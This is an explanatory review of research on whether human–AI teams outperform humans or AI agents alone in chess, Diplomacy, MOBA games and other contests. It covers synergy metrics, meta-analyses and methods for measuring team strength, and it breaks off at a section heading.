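# Do human–agent teams beat humans or agents alone in competitive games?

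## Competitive games, agents and the ways people team up with them

A competitive game is a contest under fixed rules in which the sides want different outcomes and each side's result depends on what the others do. People have long played such games against each other and against computers, and since the late 1990s some have also played them in partnership with computers. A human–agent team is one or more people and one or more AI agents playing on the same side. An agent here is any program that chooses actions in a game, such as a chess engine, a trained neural network or a system built on a language model. Games are useful for studying these teams because they have a score and an opponent, and because an experimenter can run the same contest again without the person or without the agent.

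### How games set players against each other

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, describes a scale from games of pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, to games of pure conflict. Games with mixed motives cover the wide range in between.

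Chess is at the conflict end. Two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares, and the one who traps the other's king wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, so the players have nothing to negotiate about. In two-player games of this kind, each player has a strategy that secures the best result they can guarantee against any opponent, and they can follow it without knowing who the opponent is.

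When a game has three players, any two can gain at the expense of the third. Alliances also matter in Diplomacy, a board game for seven, where a player with excellent moves and no allies can still lose. Players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Each tries to hold more than half of the supply centres, the spaces on the map that count as points. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, point out that simultaneous moves force players to communicate if they want to work together.

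Contests between teams combine total conflict between the teams with a common interest within each one. In Honor of Kings, a five-a-side video game, two teams fight over resources on one map until one destroys the other's crystal. A newcomer therefore has to fight well and also fit in with four teammates.

Capture-the-flag security contests and bargaining games are less obvious examples of competitive games. In a capture-the-flag contest, every team receives the same set of hacking challenges, each of which hides a secret string (the flag), and the team that earns the most points for flags wins. Teams do not usually interfere with one another's work. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) uses a bargaining game in which three people trade coloured chips whose values differ from player to player, and each tries to end nine turns richer than at the start. One player's gain need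 not be another's loss, so "doing better" can mean a larger share for one person or a larger total for all three.

### Four kinds of agent

A search engine chooses a move by trying out possible moves, the opponent's replies, and its own answers to those replies, down to some depth. It scores the final positions and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent plays well. Stockfish works this way, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) write in *Chessformer* that most people consider it the strongest chess engine. Experimenters can weaken or strengthen it by changing how many moves ahead it looks, which makes it a useful opponent.

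A self-play agent learns by playing against copies or past versions of itself. The best-known example in chess is DeepMind's AlphaZero, and Leela Chess Zero is its open-source counterpart. The neural network in these systems takes a position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A tree search uses both outputs to choose moves in self-play games, which become training data for the network that plays the next round. The training uses no human games. Some observers find the resulting style alien, while others thought AlphaZero played more like a person than older engines did.

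A behavioural clone is instead trained to do what people do. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model is given a situation and predicts the action a person took, and training corrects the prediction (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*). McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, applied this to chess with a model named Maia. They kept AlphaZero's general network design, trained it on games between people on the website Lichess, and removed the look-ahead search. Maia has nine versions, one for each band of player ratings (a measure of playing strength) from 1100 to 1900.

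A chess engine weakened by limiting its search depth makes different mistakes from the ones people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to various depths and found that the stronger versions generally predicted people's moves better, even the moves of weak players.

Clones have improved since. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes three later models. Maia-2 put all skill levels into a single network. Allie treated a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text, and also predicted thinking time and resignations. Maia-3 returned to using the board position as input, with one unit of input per square. Monroe and colleagues, who built Maia-3, report that it picks the move the person actually played in 57.1% of test positions, against 51.6% for the original Maia. They also used the same network design in Leela to make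 it play more strongly. A clone and a self-play agent can thus share an architecture but differ in whose moves they learned to predict.

Researchers often use a clone in place of a person because no volunteer will play thousands of games. The clone matches the person's move only 57% of the time, though no model could match every move, since two players of equal rating often choose differently in the same position. Experimenters also can't use a clone that only predicts moves to learn when a person would listen to a partner.

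Language-model agents play from text. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess set-up in which the model receives the current position and the moves so far in standard notation and must reply with one move. It gets no list of legal moves. After an illegal reply it is told only that the move was invalid, and a fourth failure on the same turn loses the game. A conventional engine has the rules and the board written into its code, whereas a language model has to keep track of both itself. However, language models can also play games that involve conversation, such as Diplomacy, where the agent Cicero combines a language model with strategic reasoning to negotiate and choose moves. In security contests, the agent typically plans a step, executes a command, reads the output and repeats the process until it finds the flag or exhausts its budget.

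### Four ways to share a side

What matters most about a human–agent team is who commits it to an action, and here experimenters have tried several arrangements.

Sometimes the person's job is to choose between recommendations. In the "freestyle" chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008, a player and a chess program could enter together as a "centaur". Both analysed the position, and the player made the final decision. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such teams, with Maia in place of the human, Leela as the machine, and Stockfish as the opponent. When Maia and Leela agree on a move, the team plays it. When they disagree, a manager, which in these simulations is always a program, picks one of the two moves. The design separates two parts of a centaur player's work, forming an opinion about the move and judging whose opinion to trust in that position. A person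 might be good at one and poor at the other.

An adviser leaves the whole decision to the person, who can also do something it didn't recommend. Gu and colleagues built an adviser called Pholus for Diplomacy. It computes what Cicero would do in the player's position and shows the moves, the messages or both, updating its suggestions each time the player sends a message. The player can follow all, some or none of the suggested orders. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between an Advisor, which makes the first suggestion, and a Coach, which criticises the person's own proposal before they send it.

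An agent can also play as a teammate, with its own character or its own share of the moves. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) put agents and people on the same side in Honor of Kings and let them exchange commands. Each command specifies where to go, what to do there and how long to do it, as in "go to the dragon and attack it until it dies". People send commands by dragging a signal onto a small map, agents send theirs in the same form, and each agent chooses which of the commands it receives to carry out. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used team versions of chess to test pairs of programs, one strong and one weak. In their tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it. In "hand and brain", a variant popular among human players, the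 brain names a type of piece and the hand chooses the move with it.

Finally, the person can hand over whole tasks. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed a 24-hour university contest in which participants could ask an AI assistant about a single step or give it an entire challenge. Zhu and colleagues offered their bargainers a Delegate, which made and answered offers for them. When the person delegates whole tasks, the team begins to resemble the agent alone, and the person only decides what to hand over and checks the results.

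Zhu and colleagues relate their modes to a scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, which runs from full human control to full machine control. Real teams move along this scale as they play. In the bargaining experiment, for example, each player decided every turn whether to use the available agent or act on their own.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" can mean that a person takes part in the play, or that people's data and feedback shape the agent's training, after which the agent may play alone. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that writers use the term broadly but often mean the training sense. During training, people may demonstrate the task, state which of two behaviours they prefer, or answer the agent's questions when it is uncertain. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement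 Learning* (2024) also includes a person stepping in to stop a learning agent before it makes a catastrophic error.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, instead classify systems by who is in control. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people supply labels, advice or corrections, and propose "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which the person decides and the AI assists. This distinction is helpful, but it is separate from whether a person takes part in the play. Someone who sends commands to agents in Honor of Kings is taking part, yet the agents still select which commands to follow.

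In chess, training on human data and teaming up with a human can occur separately. Maia was trained on millions of human games and can play with no human at the board. Leela was trained without human games, but a player can consult it during a game. Carroll and colleagues combined the two by training an agent alongside a behavioural clone of human players and then pairing it with real people. A human and an agent form a team only when both take part in the play, though human training data can make the agent a better or worse teammate.

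People also learn from agents. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network, kept those that were both new to human chess and teachable, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then made their own decisions without a machine. This is instruction, which an experimenter can judge by testing the person before and after. It also complicates the study of teams, because someone who plays several games with an agent may play differently alone afterwards.

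### The question, and why a helper can become a hindrance

To test for synergy, the person, the agent and the team each play the same game under the same conditions, against a stated opponent or field of opponents and with the same measure of success. The team shows synergy if it does better than whichever of its members does better alone. This is a stricter standard than augmentation, which requires only that the team do better than the unaided person.

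Whether a human–agent team beats the agent alone may depend on how strong the agent is, even if the person stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person errs in 20% of positions and replaces the agent's move in 20 positions out of 100, chosen no better than at random. If the agent errs in 40% of positions, the replacements reduce the mistakes in those 20 moves from about eight to about four. If the agent errs in only 2%, they increase the mistakes from fewer than one to about four. To help the strong agent, the person has to know where it goes wrong, and even a good player may not know that. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel" because it has many more chances to worsen the choice than to improve it.

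The problem is worse when a move is excellent only if precise moves follow it, as can happen in chess. Hamade and colleagues remark that people who adopt an engine's recommendation often cannot follow it up. A team that alternates between a strong and a weak player may therefore do badly with moves that would have won for the strong player alone.

Training adds a further difficulty because a self-play agent learns with players like itself. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show why this matters little when a human is the opponent but a great deal when a human is the partner. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human replies badly. In the cooperative tree, the agent chooses a branch that leads to a shared payoff of 8 if the partner plays correctly. The partner makes a mistake and both receive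 1, the worst outcome on the tree. Both cases apply at once in a five-a-side game, where the agent can gain from its opponents' mistakes but lose from its teammates'.

People may still have something to add to a strong agent. Even a very strong agent may have weaknesses that a human partner can learn to recognise. People can also help with decisions other than individual moves, such as which programs to consult or when to stop and check. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, attributed the advantage of a well-run team to this kind of decision. How much people can add differs from game to game and changes as agents improve.

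## What a team has to beat, and how often teams do

Let V be the average result a player or team gets under stated conditions, such as a win rate against a particular opponent. Augmentation is V(team) minus V(human). Synergy is V(team) minus the larger of V(human) and V(agent).

When the person is stronger than the agent, both formulas give the same number, because the larger of the two values is V(human). They differ only when the agent is stronger, as the best chess engines are. Augmentation is then easy to achieve because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes, the person could follow the agent's advice every time. But that would leave little reason to include the person.

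Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, argue that most people who talk about the potential of human–AI teams mean synergy, since without it they could just use the better member alone. They think augmentation is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. It is also the right measure for someone who wants to play Diplomacy better without letting an agent play for them.

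### Teams with several seats

These formulas assume that the person and the agent can each play the game alone. In a five-a-side game neither can, so whole teams have to be compared. Let V(h, a) be the result of a team of h humans and a agents, where h + a = n, the team size. Augmentation becomes V(h, a) − V(n, 0), the gain over an all-human team. Synergy becomes V(h, a) − max[V(n, 0), V(0, n)], the gain over the better of the all-human and all-agent teams.

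The teams being compared have to be the same size because an extra player usually helps, whether human or agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each human adds 6 points to a team's strength and each agent adds 10, regardless of who else is on the team. Five humans are then worth 30 points, five agents 50, and two humans with three agents 42. The mixed team has an augmentation of 12 and a synergy of −8. As long as contributions add up like this, every mixed team scores between the all-human and all-agent teams, and none has positive synergy. A mixed team can score above both only if its players help each other, for example by covering a teammate's weakness or taking the role that suits them. An experimenter can look for this by testing every mixture from n humans to n agents.

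A mixed team that loses to five agents may lose partly because its members have not practiced together. Self-play agents have trained for a long time with partners like themselves, while the people in the experiment may never have played with the agents or with one another.

A chess centaur is an awkward case because it fills one seat but has two members that can each suggest a move. Two people consulting each other, or two engines, would also fill one seat.

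### Other explanations for a win

A human–agent team may do well just because it has two members. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, start from earlier findings that predictions improve when several different machine classifiers are combined, or several people. So when a human–agent team beats both of its members, it is still unclear whether mixing a human with an agent helped. Replacing the agent with a second human of similar strength, or the human with a second agent, would help to settle this.

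Unequal time or computing power can make the comparison misleading in the same way. Suppose the agent alone gets one second per move, while the team gets two minutes, during which the agent keeps searching. The team then has a stronger agent than the one it competes with. The agent alone should get the same time and hardware as the team, and the person alone should get the same time. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report completion time and financial cost along with accuracy, because a team may take far longer to achieve a small gain.

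Whether a team beats the agent alone also depends on which agent it is compared with. In their simulated chess teams, Shoresh and Loewenstein had Leela play without search, as Maia does, and made it stronger by loading stronger networks. This suits a study of how a manager chooses between two partners. However, a team's win over Leela without search does not show that it can beat Leela with search or the strongest engine available. Someone testing whether two partners complement each other can compare the team with the agent that is on it, but someone deciding what to enter in a tournament needs to compare it with the strongest agent that the rules allow.

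The usual formula for the baseline averages each member's results and then picks the better average. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, instead picks the better member in each case and then averages, and proves that this baseline is at least as hard to beat as the usual one. Imagine 100 chess positions in which the person finds the best move 60 times, the agent finds it 70 times, and at least one of them finds it 85 times. The usual baseline is 70 and Ferrario's is 85, so a team that finds 80 best moves shows synergy under the usual baseline but not under Ferrario's.

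A team that only plays moves its members proposed can't score above 85. Ferrario proves a general version of this for prediction tasks, where a team that always selects one of its members' answers never beats the case-by-case baseline. For such teams I would treat 85 as a ceiling, the score from trusting the right partner every time, and keep 70 as the score to beat. The proof doesn't carry over to the results of whole games, because a team that mixes two players' moves reaches positions that neither would have reached alone and can win a game that both would have lost.

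### Two teams with the same AI

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 online workers to classify 30 items each. Depending on the group, the items were hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or photographs of birds. In each task, a third worked unaided and a third saw an AI's answer. The rest saw the answer and also got a note whenever the item was of a kind the AI often got wrong. The researchers simulated the AI, fixing its answers so that 22 of the 30 (73%) were right, but told participants that it was 90% accurate.

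Vaccaro and colleagues use two of these tasks to show how much team results can vary. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. Augmentation was therefore 69 − 55 = 14 percentage points, and synergy was 69 − 73 = −4. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 90 − 81 = 9 points. The team scores match those of the groups that saw the notes, so they apply to people who had been warned about the AI's weak spots.

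Comparing how many of the AI's answers people corrected with how many they spoiled helps explain the difference. The team's accuracy minus the AI's equals the share of cases in which the AI was wrong and the team right, minus the share in which the AI was right and the team wrong. On the reviews, people spoiled four more answers per hundred than they corrected. On the birds, the AI made 27 mistakes per hundred, and people corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled.

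Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits these two cases, but it fits the satellite images less well. People alone scored about 90% there, well ahead of the AI, and Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference among the three groups. This hardly refutes the idea, since people at 90% have little room to improve, but it does show that being better than the AI doesn't guarantee a gain.

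How the AI presented its advice also mattered. The mock AI was right only 20% of the time on two similar woodpecker species. People who saw its answer without a note did worse on these birds than people who had no AI. People who saw the note did about as well as the unaided group. On the reviews, the notes didn't help people with the items the notes flagged, but people improved by following the AI more often on the other items.

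Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy in decisions with two possible answers, assuming that the team always keeps an answer both members gave. If the AI is the more accurate member, the team shows synergy exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in overruling the AI. If the person is more accurate, the team shows synergy exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in giving way to the AI.

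They then looked at seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. In a study of knee scans, the final diagnosis was right in 203 cases where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 249 cases where the AI was right. The radiologists improved from 76% to 77% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 80%. In a study of colorectal endoscopy, the final diagnosis was right in 1,199 cases where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 424 cases where the AI was right. The clinicians scored 80% with the AI's help, compared with 77% for the clinicians alone and 73% for the AI alone.

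Campagner and colleagues could get the data for seven studies, most of them with a simulated AI. The team beat both the clinicians and the AI in all three studies where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, even if only by a percentage point, but it did worse than the AI in all four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this second pattern a "dominance trap". I wouldn't put much weight on such a clean split if larger reviews hadn't found something similar.

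### What two meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which usually means putting different measures onto one scale. Hedges' g does this by dividing the difference between two group averages by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. It also includes a correction for small samples:

g ≈ [1 − 3/(4N − 9)] × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

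Here N is the total number of participants across both groups. Suppose a team averages 69% and its baseline averages 73%, with 25 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points. The raw difference is −0.40 standard deviations, and the correction brings g to −0.39. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores varied half as much, the same four-point difference would give a g twice as large. A g from these studies therefore can't be converted into a number of extra wins.

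Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. (An experiment with several conditions or measures yields several effect sizes.) On average, teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) and much better than the weaker of the two working alone (g = 1.14), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

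Synergy depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone, averaging +0.46 where the human was better and −0.54 where the AI was. About two thirds of the effect sizes came from tasks where the AI was better, so the overall average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis is much more informative about AI advisers than about agents that act as players themselves.

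Results also vary widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, Vaccaro and colleagues found positive synergy in 140 of 315 effect sizes, or 44%. They estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between the effects, and the rest is sampling error. Synergy averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose among set options or give a number. It averaged +0.19 in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, though with only 34 effect sizes this was not significantly different from zero. Choosing a chess move resembles a decision task, while writing a message to an ally in Diplomacy resembles a creation task.

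Very few of these experiments divided the work in advance. In one that did, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. The model kept the images on which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the person, and passed the rest to the person. The team scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, an AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries people wrote alone scored 5.8. Across the four effect sizes from experiments of this kind, average synergy was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to conclude much.

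Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis on newer systems in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. AI agents did the searching, screening, reading and data extraction, going through 15,495 records and keeping 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Unlike the earlier analysis, *AutoAnalysis* included experiments that hadn't tested the AI alone. Most of the experiments hadn't, so only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, can be used to measure synergy.

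| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation, g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so their agreement is notable. The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is harder to interpret. I wouldn't conclude that teams are getting worse, because the intervals overlap and the newer figure became −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments. There is no sign that teams are getting better either, which is a little surprising because average synergy in the 2024 analysis had risen from −0.56 among studies published in 2020 to +0.11 among those from 2023.

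In the 2026 analysis, teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task had higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and higher synergy (p = 0.031). This is more encouraging than the four effect sizes from 2024, but it compares different experiments, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The p-values were not corrected for the number of such comparisons, and the findings were reported as exploratory.

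Having agents run the review could also have introduced errors. As a check, an agent built on a different company's model re-examined random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about inclusion, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also audited samples themselves. These checks are small, but it is also somewhat reassuring that the results closely match the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

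### Did people have a chance to learn?

A person who has just started using an AI can't know where it makes mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments gave people no chance to learn this, which they say partly explains the poor average result. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that in the typical experiment, people made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and without ever learning which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where people learned the right answer afterwards. These supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

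Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. (The estimates don't subtract exactly because they come from a statistical model that averages over many assumptions.) The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit with and without an effect, was 2.4. Berger and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative.

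The evidence for an effect of feedback was stronger in studies where the AI explained its answers. In those studies, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, and the Bayes factor for the difference was 21. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. Without feedback, an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. The 2024 analysis averaged over studies with and without feedback, which could be why it found no overall effect of explanations.

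I find the argument plausible, but the data behind it are thin. Only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. No study compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who did not. At least 36 of the 98 effect sizes from the ten studies Berger and colleagues list come from a single paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). It used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, a choice meant to give synergy a better chance. All of its teams beat both the person and the AI working alone, and explanations added no significant benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence. Some of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from evenly matched partners.

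Berger and colleagues tried to rule out explanations of this kind by adding the other study characteristics to their model one at a time. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. That helps, but it can't replace an experiment that gives feedback to some people and withholds it from others, and they also say such an experiment is needed.

They also point out, in support of their case, that most studies report an average over all trials, so the early trials, when people are still learning, lower the result. In three studies with published data for each trial, they found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. But learning to agree with a stronger AI only brings the team closer to the AI's own level. To exceed that level, the person has to learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

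### From single decisions to games

Most of these experiments consist of separate cases, so misidentifying a woodpecker in one photograph doesn't make the next one harder. In a game, each decision changes the situation for the next, and small differences in accuracy can add up. Suppose one serious mistake is enough to lose a 40-move game, and an agent makes such a mistake on 1% of its moves. It gets through 67% of its games without one. If a human partner's interventions raise the rate to 2%, that share falls to 45%. If the partner prevents mistakes instead, the share rises. An average over separate decisions could therefore understate how much a partner hurts or helps the team.

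Accuracy also weights every mistake equally, although some mistakes affect the result of a game more than others. A team could choose worse moves than its agent most of the time and still win more often if the person steps in at the few moments that decide the game. A team could also choose better moves than its agent most of the time and win less often.

Unlike photographs, opponents can adapt to how a team plays. If a person overrules the agent whenever a position looks dangerous, an opponent who notices can create positions that only look dangerous. But a team may also be harder to predict than an agent that always plays in the same style. V(team) therefore depends on the opponent, and a team might show synergy against one opponent but not another.

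A regular player may spend hundreds of hours with the same agent, and a single game of chess can involve more decisions than the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis. But the feedback is often poor, and Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. A player who loses after 40 moves doesn't learn from the result which of several disagreements with the agent caused the loss. Analysing the game afterwards with an engine could help, at least if that engine is stronger than the one on the team.

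These averages leave out some relevant evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis excludes tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone, which would include any game that needs a full team. They also excluded simulations, which rules out any chess team in which a program stands in for the person.

The few experiments on sequential decisions are more encouraging than the averages. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants repeatedly decided how much stock to order. People alone, a language model alone and the two together all had access to the same conventional ordering algorithm, so it can't explain a difference between them. The team scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the other two, a gain of about 10%. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), thousands of people played a game about containing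 wildfires. At each step, the AI narrowed the set of actions and the person chose among those left. People didn't have to judge when to defer to the AI, and the teams beat both people alone and the AI alone.

Making decisions in sequence therefore doesn't by itself prevent synergy. But neither task had an opponent. In the ordering experiment, demand followed the same course whoever placed the orders, and a wildfire does not adapt to exploit a team's weaknesses.

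## How to measure a team's strength in a game

Comparing a team with its members requires a suitable opponent, balanced starting conditions, a way of scoring, and enough games to tell a real difference from luck.

### Choosing the opponent

A team's strength is easiest to measure against a fixed opponent. In the game Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues had every human–agent team play against the same team of agents, so no team could win more often by facing weaker opponents.

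An engine given a fixed time per move can vary in strength between computers, because a faster computer searches more positions in that time. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish play itself with 10 milliseconds per move. When they repeated the games with the same settings on another computer, using a newly written program to run them, the share of draws at the weakest setting rose from 1.1% to 18.8%. They could not tell whether the computer or the program caused the rise. In later games they limited the engine to 3,000 positions per move instead, which makes the amount of search the same on any machine.

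Even a fixed opponent has weaknesses, and a team may do well only because it exploits them. For example, in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 rock-paper-scissors programs from two old competitions. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. One of the programs plays scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each.

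Suppose an agent picks its moves at random and so averages zero points against any opponent. Its human partner notices that the current opponent plays mostly scissors and has the team play rock every time. The team now wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, a gain of 0.4 points per round, or 400 per 1,000-round match. But always playing rock would lose every round against an opponent that always plays paper, and Lanctot and colleagues found that it lost by 610 points on average against their whole pool of 43 programs. A sensible partner would stop playing rock after a few losses, but an experimenter who had tested the team only against the opponent that favors scissors would have no evidence of that.

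A pool of opponents gives a broader test, and the experimenter can report both a player's average result and its result against its most dangerous opponent. The two measures can rank players differently. In the rock-paper-scissors pool, a program called Phasenbott averaged 232 points per match but lost by 112 to its most dangerous opponent. Another, Biopic, averaged only 196 but never lost by more than 37. Phasenbott is the better choice for a tournament against randomly chosen opponents, and Biopic is safer if opponents can choose whom to challenge. Even the result against the most dangerous opponent in a pool can understate how heavily a player can lose. Lanctot and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat each of the 43 players in the pool. On average, the most dangerous opponent already in the pool had won by only about 75% of the trained programs' margin.

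In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. These opponents don't play Go well, but they lure KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts can learn to do the same without a computer's help. A human partner who recognised the trap might help KataGo a great deal against someone who knew how to set it, but add nothing against ordinary strong players.

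Playing against humans is the most realistic test of whether a team can cope with people who adapt. But human opponents learn during the experiment, so the last team they face may meet better opposition than the first. Randomizing the order in which they face the teams spreads the effect of that learning across all the teams.

### Balancing sides, seats and starting positions

White moves first in chess and has an advantage. According to *Fairer Chess* (2021), White wins 55% of the tournament games that have a winner when the players are rated 2100 or above, and 64% among elite players. A team that got White more often could look stronger than it is, so experimenters can alternate colours. In Diplomacy, the seven powers are also unequal, and Gu and colleagues found that playing as France gave the greatest advantage. Experimenters can rotate the powers, assign them at random, or adjust for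 them in the analysis.

Engines also need varied starting positions, or they may play nearly the same game over and over. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a comparison of chess engines, started each game from a position chosen at random from a list of 256. Playing every position twice, with colours reversed, keeps either side from benefiting from a position that favours White or Black.

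In real-time games, an agent can win by reacting faster than any person. Gao and colleagues lengthened their agents' total reaction delay from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring it closer to that of strong human players. The added delay makes sense for comparing decisions, but it removes part of the agents' real advantage, which matters when measuring which team would win under the game's ordinary rules.

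### Win rates, scores and Elo ratings

The win rate is the share of games won. It works well in Honor of Kings, where every match has a winner, but it can mislead in chess because it counts a draw the same as a loss. In the original games that Flick and colleagues ran, White's win rate fell from 51.0% at the weakest engine setting to 42.4% at the strongest. But White did hardly any worse relative to Black, whose win rate also fell as draws rose from 1.1% to 16.2%.

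The draw-adjusted score counts a draw as half a win:

s = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

By this measure, White scored about 53.4% at the weakest setting and 51.8% at the strongest, assuming draws were equally common in the games with forced White and forced Black openings.

Elo ratings put such scores on a scale. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

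E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. To turn a match score into a rating difference, one solves for D:

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 54% makes a team about 28 rating points stronger than its opponent. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists 54% for differences of 26 to 32 points. The same increase in score is worth more the further the score is above 50%. Going from 50% to 54% is worth 28 points, but going from 90% to 94% is worth 96. At 100% the formula gives infinity, so measuring the strength of a team that wins every game requires a stronger opponent.

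Comparing Elo ratings also requires assuming that a single number can describe each player's strength. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Converting the first two figures to Elo differences and adding them predicts that A should beat C in only 57% of games. The title of *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games as "transitive, not additive", which fits this example because the order A, B, C is consistent but the Elo differences don't add up. Flick and colleagues found that their strongest Stockfish setting scored 93.8% against the middle one but only 93.9% against the weakest, even though the middle setting won all 200 of its games against the weakest.

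When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ratings can describe the results. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found such cycles in data from games between people. Elo ratings also depend on who is in the pool, and adding near-copies of one agent can distort them. A team's rating from a pool with ten versions of Stockfish mostly reflects how well the team plays against Stockfish. The score against each opponent is therefore worth publishing along with the rating.

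Recording only who won a game with many players yields very little information. Gu and colleagues instead counted the supply centres each Diplomacy player gained or lost on every turn, which gave them many observations per game. They used a regression to estimate how advice affected this number, adjusting for the power played, the turn and whether the player was a novice. However, a player who gains centres early may provoke the neighbours into an alliance and lose, so centres gained per turn can't fully replace the final result.

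### Judging the moves instead of the result

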